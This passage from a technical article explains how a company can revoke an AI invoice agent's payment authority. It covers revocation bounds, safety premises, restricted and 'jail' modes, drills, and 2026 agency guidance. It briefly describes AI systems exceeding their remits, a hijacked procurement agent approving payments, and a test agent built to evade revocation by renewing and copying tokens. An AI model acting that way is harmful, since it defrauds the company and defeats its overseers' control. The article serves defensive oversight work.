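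| E, without it | 421 s | 5 | 5 | $10,000 |
| E, without it or a limit on uses | 421 s | No limit | 22 | $44,000 |

The rate has to be a limit that the gateway enforces, because an agent that usually pays every 20 seconds could start paying more often. If the gateway limits neither the rate nor the number of uses, the formula gives no bound.

When the gateways apply their limits separately, the company has to add the results, which come to five payments with the 60-second limit at E. It must also add payments already in flight if the enforcement point checks before the commit, as these gateways do. C adds one payment, and the entries at D add three if they carry no epoch, which brings the total to nine payments worth up to $18,000. Payments in flight also extend the time bound *W*, because a payment that E accepts at 14:01:02 may commit some time later.

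A payment service with a fence doesn't need this addition, because it checks at the commit. In the example, the revocation reaches it after 0.8 seconds, so the formula gives one payment, which is C. But the service has to enforce the rate itself, because network delays could make several older requests arrive together.

### The safety claim

The design is meant to guarantee that after *t* + *W*, where *t* is the time of the revocation, the agent can cause no more payments. This follows from four premises:

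1. Every payment passes through an enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point checks the agent's authority when the payment commits.
3. Within *W* of a revocation, every enforcement point has learned of it or refuses payments.
4. No other authority covers the same payment.

Suppose a payment requested by the agent commits after *t* + *W*. It passed through an enforcement point, which checked the authority at the commit and by then either had received the revocation or was refusing payments. The payment must therefore have used some other authority, which premise 4 excludes. Without premise 4, it still follows that the withdrawn authority has stopped working, but the invoice may be paid under another authority.

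Mediation is the hardest premise to establish, because a company can list the paths to a payment that it knows about but can't prove that there are no others. If the agent can also log in to the bank through a browser, the verifier could correctly clear every listed service while payments continue. Comparing the bank's statements with the payment service's records would reveal the browser payments, but only after the agent had made some.

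Some services offer no means of revocation. For example, a supplier may treat any email from the agent as a firm order. Zhou and Zhang note that outside services differ in what they support. Cancellation may prevent a pending action, duplicate detection makes a permitted retry safe, and a status report can settle an unknown outcome. If a service supports none of these, the second premise is false, however well the company runs its own systems. The company could hold each order in its broker for a minute before sending it. A revocation would then stop any order still waiting, but every order would go out a minute later. For payments that can't wait, the company has to accept the risk or not let agents use the service.

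**Bounded delivery.** A gateway that refuses payments when it lacks a recent revocation list also blocks legitimate ones, so staff may want an emergency switch that makes it accept old lists. The premise fails whenever someone uses that switch, so the company should treat its use as an extension of *W*. Bounded delivery also doesn't limit losses before the finance manager revokes the agent's authority, because *W* starts only then. If the agent began paying fraudulent invoices at 13:30 and nobody noticed until 14:00, it could have made 90 payments worth $180,000. A one-minute bound would limit further losses to $6,000, so after a certain point faster detection reduces losses more than faster revocation does.

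**Other authority.** Companies often want several people and programs to be able to pay a supplier, so premise 4 will usually be false for some payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a procurement agent whose outputs other agents trust. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. Revoking that agent's access would not stop other agents from acting on its earlier outputs. The company could instead place a hold on every invoice the agent had handled, so that the payment service refuses to pay those invoices no matter who makes the request. The hold would also delay legitimate invoices until someone had reviewed them.

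### What stopping costs

A revocation can leave work half done. Suppose the agent asked an outside provider at 13:59:40 to pay a supplier $1,400, and the request timed out. The revocation blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the first payment went through. If the $1,400 counts towards a monthly budget, the company must also decide whether to keep it reserved. Zhou and Zhang warn that releasing it too early could lead to overspending, while reserving it indefinitely could block valid payments.

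Handing the work to another agent can lead to a duplicate payment. A provider can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by planning the task again. If the new agent splits the original $1,400 payment into two of $700, neither will have the original identifier, so the provider may process all three. The company should therefore find out what happened to the first request before anyone takes over the invoice.

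The company can compensate for some effects, for example by arranging a refund. The agent no longer has the authority to do this, so the company should give that authority to a person or a separate program in advance. Zhou and Zhang note that no compensating action reverses an unauthorised disclosure. If the agent has emailed a supplier's bank details to an outsider, the company can only warn the supplier.

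Anyone who can revoke authority can also interrupt the company's business, by mistake or on purpose. Because a retired epoch stays invalid, a manager who picks the wrong agent has to make a new grant, and someone has to approve the queued payments again. For the invoice agent, this disruption is small compared with the risk of waiting. A mistaken ten-minute stop delays 30 payments, but each minute's delay in stopping a compromised agent could cost $6,000. The company could reasonably let any one of several managers revoke the agent's authority but require two of them to restore it. The balance may be different for payroll on payday, when a mistaken stop could leave employees unpaid.

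Some principals depend on a service they don't run. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that people who let agents use their online accounts should be able to end the agent's authority without closing the account. Revocation would invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work and trigger data deletion where the law requires it.

Courts and public agencies may also order a stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares AI agents with the Boeing 787, which the US aviation regulator grounded in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly the aircraft again only after modifying the battery system by an approved method. The paper describes such a stop as a sequence of detection, halt, investigation, repair, validation and conditional return. A company could plan its invoice agent's return in the same way. In the contracts that Blycha and colleagues propose, the revocation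 document would determine the legal status of what the agent did before revocation and anything it attempts afterwards, whichever technical control stopped it.

### Narrowing authority instead of ending it

Many of these problems arise because the agent loses all its authority at once. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, finds few controls between full delegation and shutdown. After Figma's Make Design feature and Microsoft's Bing chat exceeded their remits, Figma disabled the feature and Microsoft capped the length of chat sessions. Both changes affected every user.

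Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a model for reducing an agent's authority while its credentials stay valid. They separate the authority an agent received, *D*, from the part it may use at time *t*, *E*(*t*). In simplified form,

*E*(*t*) = *D* ∩ *M*(*t*) ∩ *K*(*t*),

where *M*(*t*) is the set of operations allowed in the agent's current mode, and *K*(*t*) the set that the policy allows given the latest security reports. These reports may concern the agent itself or those that delegated to it. Because the formula only removes operations from *D*, no report can give an agent more authority than it received.

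The model has three modes: normal, restricted and "jail". The company might apply them to the invoice agent like this:

| Mode | Reading | Preparing payments | Paying | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted | All invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Jail | Approved diagnostic records | No | No | No |

In restricted mode, the agent could finish its bookkeeping at 14:00 and leave prepared payments for a person to release. A change of mode applies to one branch of delegated work. If the sub-agent reads a malicious invoice, the policy can restrict that branch, including the main agent's work that depends on it, without restricting the main agent's other tasks. When a report needed for a decision is missing or too old, the default is to refuse the operation.

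Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples but no measurements. The model relies on another system to detect trouble, and it doesn't cancel operations in progress. Jail mode changes only what the agent is allowed to do, so confining its program takes a separate sandbox.

Taking away only the agent's right to pay is still a revocation, so the company has to carry out all six steps for that right. If each permission had its own epoch, the payment service could refuse payments while the agent kept reading invoices. But an agent in restricted mode can still read bank details and ask other agents to pay. Narrowing an agent's permissions is therefore suitable when it makes mistakes, but full revocation is better if an attacker may control it.

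### Revocation drills

The company can test its bound by revoking a test agent's authority at a time its operators don't expect. The test agent should be a script that ignores notices and acts as a hostile agent might. It requests one-cent payments to an account the company owns, alternates between the gateways, tries to renew its token, passes on copies of it and leaves entries in the queue. The testers also disconnect one gateway and hold one payment between its check and its commit. Zhou and Zhang explain that the faults have to be deliberate because a normal run may leave excess permissions unused and never encounter a timeout or a concurrent request.

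| What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Time from the decision to revoke until the server records it | The company's own target, since *W* leaves this time out |
| Longest time before any enforcement point refuses | The assumed δ |
| Last commit on the old authority | *W* |
| Number of payments after the revocation | The combined bound, plus payments in flight |
| Valid payments refused, such as payroll | The number on an ordinary day |
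| Requests with an unknown outcome, and the time to settle them | The limits on outstanding requests |
| Time to restore the agent's work | The delay that suppliers will accept |

The enforcement point that is slowest to apply a revocation matters more than the average, because a hostile agent can choose to send its requests through it. Blocked attempts should be counted separately from completed payments, using the bank account and the payment service's records, since the gateways may be wrong about what they stopped.

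Lu recommends verifying again whenever the relevant configuration changes, so a new gateway or payment provider is a reason to run another drill. Drills are good at finding broken connections and forgotten queues, but poor at measuring rare failures. Even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Official guidance in 2026

The most detailed public guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Several of its recommendations match parts of this design. The guidance warns that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only at startup. It recommends refusing any agent or key missing from a trusted registry, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It also says that agents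 should not change their own privileges, and that any delegation they start without approval needs an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

The guidance recommends that agents stop by default and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. It also asks organisations to make it possible to interrupt agents while they are running and reverse their actions afterwards, and to test their procedures for containing and recovering from a compromised agent. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for ways to interrupt or halt agents, along with monitoring and logs.

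The agencies' advice on designing, developing and deploying agents sets no deadline for a revocation to take effect, but the agencies do advise that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice might not let an agent pay invoices at all, or might let it prepare payments for a person to release.

NIST's guidance on incident response is at an earlier stage. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) describe their work as sketching the problem. They cite the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident-response practice. Lu also refers to joint guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. That guidance doesn't cover an invoice agent in ordinary use, so the agent's owner has to choose *W* and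 show that the design meets it.
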